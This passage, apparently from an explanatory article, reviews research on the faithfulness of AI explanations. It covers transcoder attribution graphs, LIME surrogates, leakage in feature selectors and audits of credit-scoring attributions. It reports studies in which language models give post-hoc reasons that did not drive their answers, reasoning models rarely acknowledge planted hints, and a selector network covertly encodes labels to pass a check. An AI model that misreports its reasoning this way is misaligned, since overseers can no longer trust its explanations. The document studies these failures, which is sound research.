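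Ameisen and colleagues use a prompt that mentions visiting Aunt Sally and ends with the word "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally". The graph leaves out the interesting step, which is how the model found that word. In simpler models, researchers have shown that attention picks out an earlier token that followed the same word, here "Aunt".

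Suppose the earlier "Sally" would add 10 points to the logit at an attention weight of 1, and its actual weight is 0.9. The graph then credits "Sally" with 9 points and gives "Aunt" no credit for helping to set the weight. If changing the final "Aunt" to "Uncle" lowered the weight to 0.1, "Sally" would contribute only 1 point, but the graph would still predict 9 because it holds attention fixed. No error node appears because 0.9 × 10 is exactly right for the original prompt. A model with attention but no MLPs would have no transcoder errors, so both scores would be a perfect 1, but the graph would still omit how "Aunt" affects the weight.

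The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to features that respond to text after the label "(B)", but it did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. Ameisen and colleagues investigated manually and found three features that respond to correct answers, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. They describe their graphs as "essentially useless" in many cases where the important computation happens in attention.

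The graphs also normally leave out inactive features, even when a feature being off helps explain the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the model answers a question about a famous person, it does so partly because the "can't answer" features are off. Researchers have to suspect that such a feature matters before they can add it to the graph.

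The transcoder can also produce the right numbers while computing them differently from the model. Lange and colleagues (2026) show this in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* with a two-layer network whose weights they set by hand. The network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d, each 1 or −1, and returns 1 only if a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer checks each pair, and the second combines the results.

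The cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers exactly for all 16 possible inputs but never used a second-layer feature. Four first-layer features detected the four combinations for which the answer is 1 and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. The error terms are zero, so both scores would be 1, but the graph leaves out the step that combines the two results. Cutting the connection between the layers breaks the original network but would not change the transcoder's answer.

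Lange and colleagues argue that the training objective encourages this shortcut because it penalizes active features but adds little penalty when an active feature writes to additional layers. Per-layer transcoders can't learn this shortcut, because only second-layer features can produce the second layer's output. The paths that raise a cross-layer transcoder's replacement score may therefore sometimes be shorter because they leave out real steps. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this risk. On one prompt, per-layer transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, and the cross-layer graph hid this interaction.

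The evidence from real language models is weaker. In GPT-2, a small older model, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had over three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. This fits the shortcut theory, but Lange and colleagues note that they can't test it directly because nobody knows the true circuits.

Olah (2025) shows in an informal note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, that a transcoder for a single layer can also misrepresent how that layer computes its output. The original network returns the absolute value of each number in its input separately. Olah made one input, with 1 in its first three positions and 0 elsewhere, appear in 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a feature that recognized this whole input and produced the three corresponding outputs together.

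A feature of this kind might add the first three inputs, subtract 2, replace a negative result with zero, and write the result to all three outputs. For the repeated input, it gives 3 − 2 = 1, which is correct. If the first input falls to 0.9, the feature writes 0.9 to all three outputs, but the original network gives 0.9, 1 and 1.

Olah proposes training the transcoder to match the layer's *Jacobian* as well as its output. The Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the toy model, this essentially removed the false feature. Olah cautions that a transcoder could learn to manipulate its gradients, and that a perfect match may not be desirable in real models, where each neuron helps represent several concepts.

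### Testing the graph by changing the model

Researchers can find some of these mistakes by changing a feature's contribution inside the original model and checking whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. Ameisen and colleagues set the features for the final 6 of 36 to the negative of their normal values. The last-digit pathway weakened, the size pathway stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The new last digit, 8, is what 9 + 9 would give. When they did the same to the features for the 9 in 59, the model answered 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The experiment is good evidence for separate pathways, but the graph doesn't reliably predict the exact answers.

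Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader test on 20 prompts, setting each feature in the graphs to zero in turn. The rank correlation between a feature's predicted influence on later features and the measured effect was 0.72. This figure probably overstates how well the test confirms the graphs. With fixed attention patterns, a feature's direct effect on another is almost guaranteed to agree with the graph, because both come from the same weights. They point out that the test is informative mainly because it checks whether the effects further along the chain also occur.

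In a third test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in roughly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalized squared error was about 0.4. Both measures got worse over further layers, and the sizes of the effects diverged especially badly. The researchers suspect that the fixed normalization denominators are partly responsible. The largest transcoders reconstructed the MLPs best but were slightly less accurate in this test, so smaller error terms did not make the replacement model's mechanism more faithful.

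These experiments also held attention patterns fixed in the original model, so they can't detect a missing step like the one in the Aunt Sally prompt, where the change would have acted through attention. The case studies are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size, because the researchers usually chose the range of layers where an intervention had the largest effect and often had to push features well below zero to change the output.

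Hanna and Ameisen (2026) use better controls in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a study of the open Qwen-3 models. One prompt is "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". The graphs contain features for "accountant" before the model has written "an". Setting such features to zero made the correct "an" less likely. Multiplying them by five made it much more likely in cases where the model had failed, but multiplying random features didn't help. The interventions had almost no effect when the correct article was "a", which is more common.

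The interventions had much weaker effects when they were repeated with other features prevented from responding, which left only direct effects. This supports the graph's longer path, which a test of direct effects alone would have missed. In that path, the "accountant" features activate others that promote "an".

### Newer transcoders and plain neurons

Zhuo and colleagues tried to reduce the errors by letting the number of active features in a transcoder vary from layer to layer. Their method, Cross-Layer TopK, keeps the 360 strongest features for each token across all layers. The three alternatives keep 10 in every layer, keep the strongest across a batch of tokens, or use JumpReLU, the thresholding rule in Anthropic's transcoders. All four are cross-layer transcoders for the same model, and the two scores are averages over the same 100 prompts.

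| Method | Active features per token | Unexplained variance | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| 10 features in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Strongest across a batch | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

Cross-Layer TopK was best on all three measures. JumpReLU had the second-best scores despite the worst reconstruction. Zhuo and colleagues attribute its high scores to its larger number of active features, which give influence more paths around the error nodes. The new scores can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 0.61 and 0.80, which are for one prompt and a different model. Zhuo and colleagues did not test interventions, so it is unclear whether the more complete graphs are also more faithful.

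In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) challenge the assumption that better reconstruction makes a better replacement. They use "reconstruction" to mean how closely an approximation matches each MLP's output, and they count the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction. "Replacement" means how closely the whole model's predictions match the original's when the approximation runs in place of the MLPs.

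An approximation with a smaller squared error can change the model's predictions more, because later layers may ignore part of an MLP's output. Suppose the true output is (10, 3) and later layers use only the first number. Approximating it as (10, 0) gives a squared error of 9 but leaves the predictions unchanged, while approximating it as (8, 3) gives a squared error of only 4 but changes them.

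Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with the original MLPs after pruning all but the most active neurons on each token. The remaining neurons alone did badly both at reconstructing the MLPs' output and at preserving the model's predictions. They then trained a linear correction to the pruned output. The corrected neurons reconstructed the MLPs much worse than transcoders did but kept the model's predictions closer to the original. This pattern held across several models. Adding more terms to the correction improved reconstruction without bringing the predictions closer to the original, so some of what an error node contains may not matter to the output.

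The comparison gives the neurons one advantage, because the correction was trained partly to match the original predictions, while transcoders usually learn only to reconstruct MLP outputs. The result therefore doesn't prove that neurons are the better units, but it does show that ranking approximations by error size can give the wrong order. The graph score had a similar problem, since one widely used family of transcoders had higher replacement scores than pruned neurons at 10 to 100 active units per token.

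Many transcoder features were also near copies of single neurons. In later layers, these copies accounted for roughly half or more of all feature activity in most of the 13 transcoders studied. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, the transcoder's Jacobian, which describes how its output responds to small changes in its input, had a similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's. The copies alone had about the same similarity, while all the other features together had only about 0.05. Those other features can make the error terms smaller, but they add almost nothing to this similarity. Some of them still represent useful concepts, such as particular pairs of words, that single neurons don't represent cleanly.

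Another approach is to replace less of the model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies how additional training turned an ordinary language model into one that reasons at length. It keeps the ordinary model's MLPs and trains a transcoder to represent only what the additional training changed. Without any error terms, the combined model predicted a different next token from the reasoning model 9% to 14% of the time, depending on how many features were active. With the ordinary MLPs and no transcoder, it did so 28.5% of the time.

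The 50% agreement in Anthropic's test is not comparable, because that test replaced all the MLPs and left out easy tokens. Hu and colleagues avoid error terms partly because the old MLPs still do most of the computation, which their transcoder doesn't explain. But they tested their explanation on the reasoning model itself. They traced hesitation words such as "wait" to about 2.5% of the transcoder's features, and suppressing these features in the reasoning model shortened its answers with only a slight loss of accuracy.

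### How simplifying a graph can hide the errors again

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so researchers prune it before reading it. Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their influence on the output and keep those that together account for a chosen share, 80% by default. For one prompt about an invented acronym, stricter pruning had the following effect:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
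|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The score falls because Ameisen and colleagues count the removed nodes as errors. If software instead deleted the two error nodes from the small graph above and recalculated the shares, the token would supply 0.25 of the output's input and the feature 0.75, and the token would supply all of the feature's input. Both scores would rise to 1. This is proportional scaling again. It reassigns the unexplained influence to the remaining nodes, and the graph no longer shows that any influence was unexplained.

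Most readers see diagrams that are simplified further, in which researchers group similar features by hand and show only the groups they find most important. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't calculate scores for these diagrams, because they leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognize a math problem. A reader who sees only the diagram can't tell how much influence came from errors. Publishing the full graph's scores beside it would at least give readers that information.

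Summarizing can also make the scores less informative. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) build graphs with nodes for whole turns of a conversation instead of single tokens. They use sparse autoencoders, which are similar to transcoders but reconstruct a model's internal numbers instead of imitating an MLP. For a hypothetical conversation of 10 turns and 250 tokens, using turns reduces the number of possible nodes from about 128,000 to about 5,000.

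They compared three kinds of autoencoder on 300 conversations of two, four or six turns. They calculated the completeness and replacement scores, then tested the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph by changing each edge's first feature and measuring the effect on its second. The predicted direction of the effect was almost always right. As conversations got longer, both scores rose, so the graphs appeared to explain more of the model's computation, but the correlation between the predicted and measured effects fell.

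## Surrogates and written explanations made to agree with the answer

Attributions and graphs break an output into parts. Other explanations summarize the model, either as a simpler model or in words. A summary has no parts that must add up to the output, but it can match the output it explains exactly and still be wrong about how the model behaves on any other input.

### A line through one point of a curve

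A *local surrogate* is a simple model that imitates a complicated one near a single input. LIME, a widely used method of this kind, makes many altered versions of the input, runs the complicated model on them and fits a linear model to its outputs. The fit gives more weight to versions closer to the original input, as *LIMEtree* (2020) describes. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation.

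Suppose a model with one feature returns f(z) = z², and someone wants to know why it returned 9 at z = 3. Every line of the form

g(z) = 9 + s(z − 3)

also returns 9 there, whatever its slope s. The curve's own slope at that point is 6. The table compares a line with this slope, a line with a slope of −2, and the line that best fits three points of the curve.

| | At z = 2 | At z = 3 | At z = 4 | Total squared error |
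|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 4 | 9 | 16 | |
| Line through the point, slope 6 | 3 | 9 | 15 | 2 |
| Line through the point, slope −2 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 130 |
| Best-fitting line, slope 6 | 3.67 | 9.67 | 15.67 | 0.67 |

The first two lines have no error at z = 3, but someone who relied on the second would expect increasing z to lower the output, when it actually raises the output. A forced line with slope s has an error of (6 − s)(z − 3) + (z − 3)². Both terms are zero at z = 3 for any s, so checking the output there can't reveal a wrong slope. With more features, the check still doesn't constrain any of the slopes.

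At the point being explained, the best-fitting line is 0.67 above the model's output because the curve bends. Lowering the whole line to pass through the point keeps the slope right, but it triples the total squared error and removes this evidence of the bend. If the software instead closed the gap by changing the slope and keeping the constant, the slope would fall to 5.78, and the explanation itself would be worse.

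LIME doesn't require the surrogate to match the explained output exactly, so a fair test must use other inputs. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), for example, evaluates LIME by its R² on the altered inputs. On the three points above, the forced line with the right slope has an R² of 0.97, and the other has an R² of −0.79.

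The result also depends on how far the test points are from the input. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) measured LIME's fit within different distances of three explained inputs in a simple two-class dataset. The fit was significantly worse close to the input than over a wider area, because the surrogate had captured the model's overall shape. Giving the nearest samples too much weight may also make LIME's surrogate degenerate, as Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues found in *s-LIME* (2022). In the extreme case, only the explained input counts, and every line through that point fits equally well.

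### Reasons written to fit an answer

A person or a language model that knows the answer can nearly always write an explanation that leads to it. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) cites a 1977 study by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who asked people why they preferred one item to another. The participants gave plausible reasons that did not reflect how they had chosen.

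*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) shows how a language model can make its explanations agree with its answer. The researchers showed a model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly. The text up to that point was identical in every run, so the model was in the same state each time and could not have stored different choices in different runs. Yet its later answers varied across the ten options. Once it had named an option, its later preferences followed that answer about 99% of the time, and its explanations supported it.

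An explanation of why the model "had chosen" option 8 would agree with its answer, but the model had made no earlier choice to explain. In a control condition, the researchers put a secret choice and a reason for it into the text beforehand, and the model then gave that reason. So a model can report a real earlier reason, but an explanation's agreement with the answer doesn't show whether the model has done so.

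Raw attributions that don't add up to the model's output leave a gap with a size and a sign, but a written explanation can omit the model's main reason without anything visibly missing, because the reasons in a text have no required total. There is often no unadjusted version to recover either, because the model wrote the text to fit the answer from the start. Written explanations also have no counterpart to the proof that equal shares reduce the total squared error. Measuring a gap in a text requires a test, such as deriving a prediction from the text and comparing it with what the model does.

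One possible remedy is to have the model write the explanation first. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls this order *explain-then-predict*, and the reverse *predict-then-explain*. Chain of thought, in which the model reasons step by step before answering, is explain-then-predict. The model then has no written answer to justify, but it may already have computed one internally. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that on some tasks, a linear classifier can read the final answer from the model's internal activations before the reasoning begins.

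An easier check is to see whether the model gives the same answer without the reasoning. If it does, the reasoning may have been unnecessary, but it isn't necessarily misleading. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers mostly stayed the same on questions where the model had strong beliefs, and that unfaithful reasoning was more likely where its beliefs were weak.

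Reasoning can also leave out what decided the answer. Researchers test for this by planting a hint in the prompt and checking whether the model mentions using it. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a 2025 study found that reasoning models acknowledged relying on such hints less than 20% of the time.

### Can a reader predict the model's output?

*Simulatability* is how well someone can predict a model's output. In a typical test, a reader makes predictions with and without the model's explanation, and the difference in accuracy measures how much the explanation helps. The reader can be a person or another language model.

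If the reader has to predict the same output that the explanation is about, the explanation can help just by giving the answer away, which is called *label leakage*. For example, "The answer is yes because it is clearly yes" would let anyone predict the output perfectly without learning anything about the model.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to correct for this. They count an explanation as leaking if the reader can predict the output from the explanation alone, without the question. They then calculate the average gain in accuracy separately for leaking and nonleaking explanations, and give both groups equal weight:

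LAS = ½ (gain for leaking explanations + gain for nonleaking explanations),

where each gain is the accuracy with the question and explanation minus the accuracy with the question alone.

They tested explanations on two datasets. The task in SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The reader was T5, a small language model. The table gives accuracies in percent and LAS in percentage points.

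| Explanations | Accuracy, SNLI | LAS, SNLI | Accuracy, CommonsenseQA | LAS, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 98.36 | 4.31 | 90.11 | 14.73 |
| Written by a model given its answer | 99.97 | 4.34 | 92.31 | −1.31 |
| Written by a model not given its answer | 93.72 | −15.83 | 81.05 | −7.07 |

On CommonsenseQA, the explanations that gave the reader the highest accuracy had a LAS of about zero. But leakage alone doesn't make an explanation bad. The human explanations leaked the answer about 85% of the time on CommonsenseQA and 97% on SNLI, but still had a positive LAS. The explanations that a model wrote without knowing the answer did worst, because the nonleaking ones tended to mislead the reader.

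LAS only partly removes the effect of leakage. Suppose a reader predicts 70% of outputs from the question alone, 95 out of 100 explanations merely restate the answer, and the other five are useless. The gain is 30 points for the 95 and 0 for the five, so the LAS, which averages the two gains, is 15. Because the five explanations count as much as the other 95, the score is unreliable when nearly all explanations leak. The 4.34 in the table has a margin of error of 4.12.

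Hase and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate the explanations. The workers gave higher ratings to explanations that leaked the answer, but their ratings hardly correlated with LAS. Apparently, an explanation can seem good to people partly because it makes the answer obvious.

### Answers hidden in the choice of features

An explanation can leak the answer without using words. Some methods explain a prediction by highlighting a few important features. One neural network, the selector, picks the features, and a second, the predictor, must identify the correct label from them alone. If the predictor succeeds, the selected features appear to contain the reason for the label.

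Some of the FastSHAP researchers found a serious flaw in this argument. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) shows that if the two networks train together, the selector can predict the label itself and encode it in its selection. On images of handwritten digits, a method called L2X selected a single pixel per image, and its predictor was right 96.0% of the time. A single pixel's value reveals very little about a digit, but the selector could signal the label through the pixel's position, by picking one position for every 0, another for every 1, and so on.

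Jethani and colleagues prove that the training objective itself can cause this. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as labels, and training penalizes each selected feature, the best solution selects at most one feature per input.

To detect the code, they trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on random sets of features, so it learns what the features themselves reveal about the label but cannot learn the selector's code. Their own method, REAL-X, trains its predictor in the same way. The table gives the accuracy on the digits.

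| Method | Its own predictor | EVAL-X, given the same features |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

With the pixels L2X selected, EVAL-X's accuracy was barely above the 10% expected from guessing. REAL-X has an advantage in this comparison because it trains its predictor in the same way as EVAL-X. In a more independent test, two radiologists ranked four methods by whether the areas they highlighted on chest X-rays were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

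The evaluator has to be independent of the selector. If researchers trained a new predictor on the selector's choices, the predictor could learn the same code and appear to confirm the explanation. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) defines a selector as leaking the label if the label's probability given the features' values changes once we also know that the selector chose those features.

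The same coding can hide a feature that matters to every prediction. Suppose a heart scan predicts a patient's risk when a blood test for heart injury is abnormal, and a chest X-ray predicts it when the test is normal. The selector can pick either the scan or the X-ray and leave out the blood test, because the predictor can infer the test result from that choice. In three artificial datasets with a feature of this kind, REAL-X always selected it, but L2X did so only 24% to 62% of the time. *Hide&Seek* (2026) shows that the problem also occurs under less restrictive conditions than those in the original proofs.

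Jethani and colleagues warn that a network trained to produce local linear models could encode the answer in their coefficients too. For the curve above, the network could return a flat line at 9, which would match the explained output exactly but have the wrong slope.

### Predicting answers to changed questions

Leakage is less of a problem if the reader has to predict the model's answer to a different question, because knowing the original answer is no longer enough. This test measures *counterfactual simulatability*.

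Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a large test of this kind on 18 language models. In one task, a model decided whether a patient had heart disease and explained its decision. Five other language models then predicted its answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two characteristics. The test covered 7,000 such pairs from seven datasets. Mayne and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

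NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

GPT-5.2's explanations raised average accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 35%. NSG ranged from 11% to 37% across the 18 models, so each model's explanations helped on average.

Mayne and colleagues repeated the test with explanations from models of a different family that had given the same answer. These explanations helped nearly as much as the model's own.

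| Model family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every model family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But about nine-tenths of the benefit remained when an outside model wrote the explanation. The outside model had reached the same answer independently, so it may have used similar criteria. Even so, most of the gain doesn't require a report of what happened inside the original model.

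Some of the gain may also come from explanations making the original answer seem less likely to change. Without explanations, the predictors predicted changes too often. GPT-5 mini wrongly predicted a change in 21.0% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, and explanations reduced this to 13.2%.

Averages also hide some bad failures. Depending on the model, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle was consistent with the first answer but can't have been the whole reason for it.

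These results don't show whether it is better to explain before or after answering, because Mayne and colleagues varied the order at random. Two studies by the same pair of researchers compare the orders directly, but their results conflict.

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had language-model judges predict the answers to altered versions of yes/no questions that require some background knowledge. Reasoning written before the answer and explanations written afterwards improved the judges' accuracy by almost the same amount. A weaker judge gained 30.2 percentage points from the former and 31.5 from the latter, while a stronger judge gained 14.9 and 15.6.

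In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) found that reasoning written before the answer raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18.4 to 24.0 percentage points on questions about Wikipedia passages. Explanations written after the answer raised it by only 2.8 to 4.5 points.

This second result doesn't prove that earlier reasoning is more faithful, because an explanation could also help the judge by supplying facts from the passage. The follow-up questions were about the same passages, but the judge's printed prompts don't include the passages. For one model, Llama 3, even a randomly chosen sentence from the passage raised the score by 4.5 points, more than the 3.2 from the model's own explanation after answering. In one printed example, the reasoning already answers the follow-up question. Llama's reasoning also raised the judge's score at predicting two other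 models by 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself. Much of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage, which had little to do with how Llama in particular reached its answer.

The first study also had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers. Explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some switched from a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

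### Changing what the explanation mentions

A more direct test is to change what an explanation cites. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a version in which researchers build new inputs from the factors described as decisive in a model's reasoning, then check whether the model's answers change accordingly.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, applied this idea to explanations written after a choice. Language models answered a question by choosing from several candidates with short profiles, then said which candidate they had ruled out and what its profile lacked. In one example, Llama 3.1 said it rejected a film because the profile didn't mention the director's death. The model switched to that film when Rastogi added a sentence about the death, but kept its original choice when the added sentence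 was an irrelevant one of similar length.

The overall results were less clear. In a run with three models and four candidates per question, the missing fact changed the choice more often than the irrelevant sentence did. When only one of the two changed the choice, it was the missing fact 3.57 times as often as the irrelevant sentence (95% interval 1.54 to 8.26). The effect was not statistically significant with three other models or with six candidates.

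The study's strongest result involved only irrelevant sentences. With six candidates, the same irrelevant sentence switched the model's answer to a candidate more often when the model had said it ruled that candidate out than when it had not mentioned the candidate. An edit can therefore change the answer even when it is unrelated to the stated reason, so tests of this kind need controls. Some false reasons can be detected without an experiment. In about 32% of the cases where a model said a specific fact was missing, the profile already contained that fact.

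*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test to find explanations in the first place. Its automated system looks for unexpected behavior in ordinary conversations, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and runs the model repeatedly on each version. For example, Gemma 3 misread a short random-number function, answering that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9 when the real range is 2 to 11. The function's parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min". Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the system renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

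This is strong evidence that the names mattered, and it doesn't depend on any explanation Gemma gives of its mistake. Karvonen and colleagues also evaluate everything against the measured effects of the edits, and don't treat their system's written explanations as ground truth.

They then tested whether tools that read a model's internal activations help another AI system predict these effects. None of the three tools improved on predictions from the conversation alone. One tool describes activations in ordinary language. Its descriptions usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

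Training on the measured effects worked better. Models that practiced predicting how edits would change their own behavior also improved on new behaviors, prompts from a different source, and tests with planted hints. Training them to write explanations gave weaker, mixed results.

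## What an auditor can still find after the adjustment

Testing explanations on edited inputs requires access to the model, but an outside auditor may have only the explanations the company publishes. An *audit failure* is a wrong explanation that passes a reasonable check, such as whether the attributions add up to the model's output. An adjustment makes such failures more likely when it closes the gap between the attributions' sum and the output and leaves no way to work out how large that gap was.

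### Recovering the gap

An auditor who sees only the adjusted attributions can't recover the original gap, whether the adjustment used equal shares or proportional scaling. In the earlier four-feature example, the target total was 3 and the raw attributions were 2, 1, 0.4 and −0.8, which left a gap of 0.4. Adding 0.1 to each gave 2.1, 1.1, 0.5 and −0.7. Raw attributions of 1.1, 0.1, −0.5 and −1.7 have a gap of 4, and adding 1 to each gives the same adjusted list. Under proportional scaling, halving every raw value changes the gap but not the scaled list.

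One more number is often enough. The adjusted list adds up to the target total T, so the auditor already knows T.

| Published with the adjusted list | How the auditor finds the gap |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | Not possible |
| Weights only | Not possible |
| Raw values, or just their sum | Subtract the raw sum from T |
| Amount added to each entry (equal shares) | Multiply it by the number of features |
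| Scaling factor k (proportional scaling) | T × (1 − 1/k) |

A residual term is itself the gap.

An auditor can sometimes work out the gap if it was divided equally among the features. Suppose a model ignores one of its ten features, and the raw method always gives ignored features exactly zero. If the published list gives this feature 2 points, those points are its share of the gap, so the gap was 20. Proportional scaling leaves a zero at zero, so it provides no such clue.

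An auditor who can run the model may be able to recompute the raw values. If the method uses random samples, the auditor also needs the original random seed, since a new sample would give a different gap.

### A lending audit with two groups

Suppose a lender uses the credit model from the first section, f = 600 + 30i − 20d + 40h + 30ih. The lender calculates attributions by raising one feature at a time from the baseline, then scales them proportionally. The unscaled attributions leave out the interaction between income and history, so the gap is 30ih and varies between applicants.

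In group 1, the typical applicant has an income slightly above average, low debt and a long credit history (i = 0.1, d = −0.7, h = 1). In group 2, the typical applicant has a higher income and more debt (i = 1, d = 1.25, h = 1).

| | Income | Debt | History | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, raw | 3 | 14 | 40 | 57 |
| Group 1, published | 3.2 | 14.7 | 42.1 | 60 |
| Group 1, exact Shapley values | 4.5 | 14 | 41.5 | 60 |
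| Group 2, raw | 30 | −25 | 40 | 45 |
| Group 2, published | 50 | −41.7 | 66.7 | 75 |
| Group 2, exact Shapley values | 45 | −25 | 55 | 75 |

The raw attributions account for 95% of the target total in group 1 but only 60% in group 2. After scaling, they account for 100% in both groups, so the auditor can no longer see this difference.

After scaling, the explanations for group 2 are still much worse than those for group 1. Their total squared error is 439, down only slightly from 450, compared with 2.7 for group 1. Scaling also distorted the number for debt, which had been correct. An applicant in group 2 would now expect to gain 41.7 points by bringing their debt down to the average, but the real gain is 25.

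If the lender published the scaling factors, 1.05 and 1.67, the auditor would see that something differs between the groups. The difference wouldn't prove discrimination, since the cause here is an interaction that matters more for group 2, but it would give the auditor a reason to look further.

### Averages that cancel the gaps

Companies often summarize a model by averaging its attributions over many people, which can hide gaps even if nobody has adjusted anything. Take two applicants with the same debt and history (d = 1, h = 1), one with an income above the average (i = 1) and one below it (i = −1). The lender's raw method gives:

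| Applicant | Income | Debt | History | Sum | Target total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 30 | −20 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Lower income | −30 | −20 | 40 | −10 | −40 | −30 |
| Average | 0 | −20 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The averages add up exactly and equal the average Shapley values, even though each applicant's explanation is wrong by 15 points for income and 15 for history. If income and history are uncorrelated across all applicants, the average gap for that population is zero. An auditor should therefore ask for the average absolute gap, which is 30 for these two applicants.

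Averages can also hide differences in what the model does. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) describes a 2025 study of US mortgage data by Babaei and colleagues. Race seemed to have little influence when judged by Shapley values for the full sample, but it was highly influential among applications for large loans. Perfect attributions for every applicant would still have hidden this difference, because it was lost when the researchers combined the attributions.

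### Studies of unequal explanations

The difference between the lender's two groups is invented, but researchers have found in real data that explanations can be more faithful for some groups than for others. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each of four datasets. They explained the models with LIME, SHAP and two kinds of surrogate for the whole model. They measured fidelity mainly by how often the explanation's prediction matched the model's.

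The table shows how far LIME's fidelity for the worst-served group fell below its average for everyone, in percentage points.

| Prediction | Groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Sex | 0.8 | 6.9 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race, five groups | 2.0 | 21.4 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Reoffending | Race, two groups | 0.1 | 0.9 |

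The differences were smaller for logistic regression, probably because LIME's linear explanations suit a model that is nearly linear. Average fidelity was above 85% for every model, so an auditor who looked only at the average could have missed how low LIME's fidelity was for one racial group on the bar exam data. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the smallest.

For SHAP, the differences between groups were all zero. Balagopalan and colleagues expected this, because SHAP's attributions add up to the model's output when it uses all the features. The explanation's prediction then always agrees with the model's, so measuring that agreement can't detect wrong attributions in any group. Forcing LIME's explanations to match the output would bring its differences to zero too. When the researchers let SHAP use fewer features, differences appeared and grew.

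They also prove a result about audits that use an explanation to judge whether a model treats two groups equally. Write B for the model's prediction and E for the explanation's. For either group, the average of E is the average of B plus the average error, E − B. Subtracting one group from the other gives

difference in E − difference in B = difference in average error.

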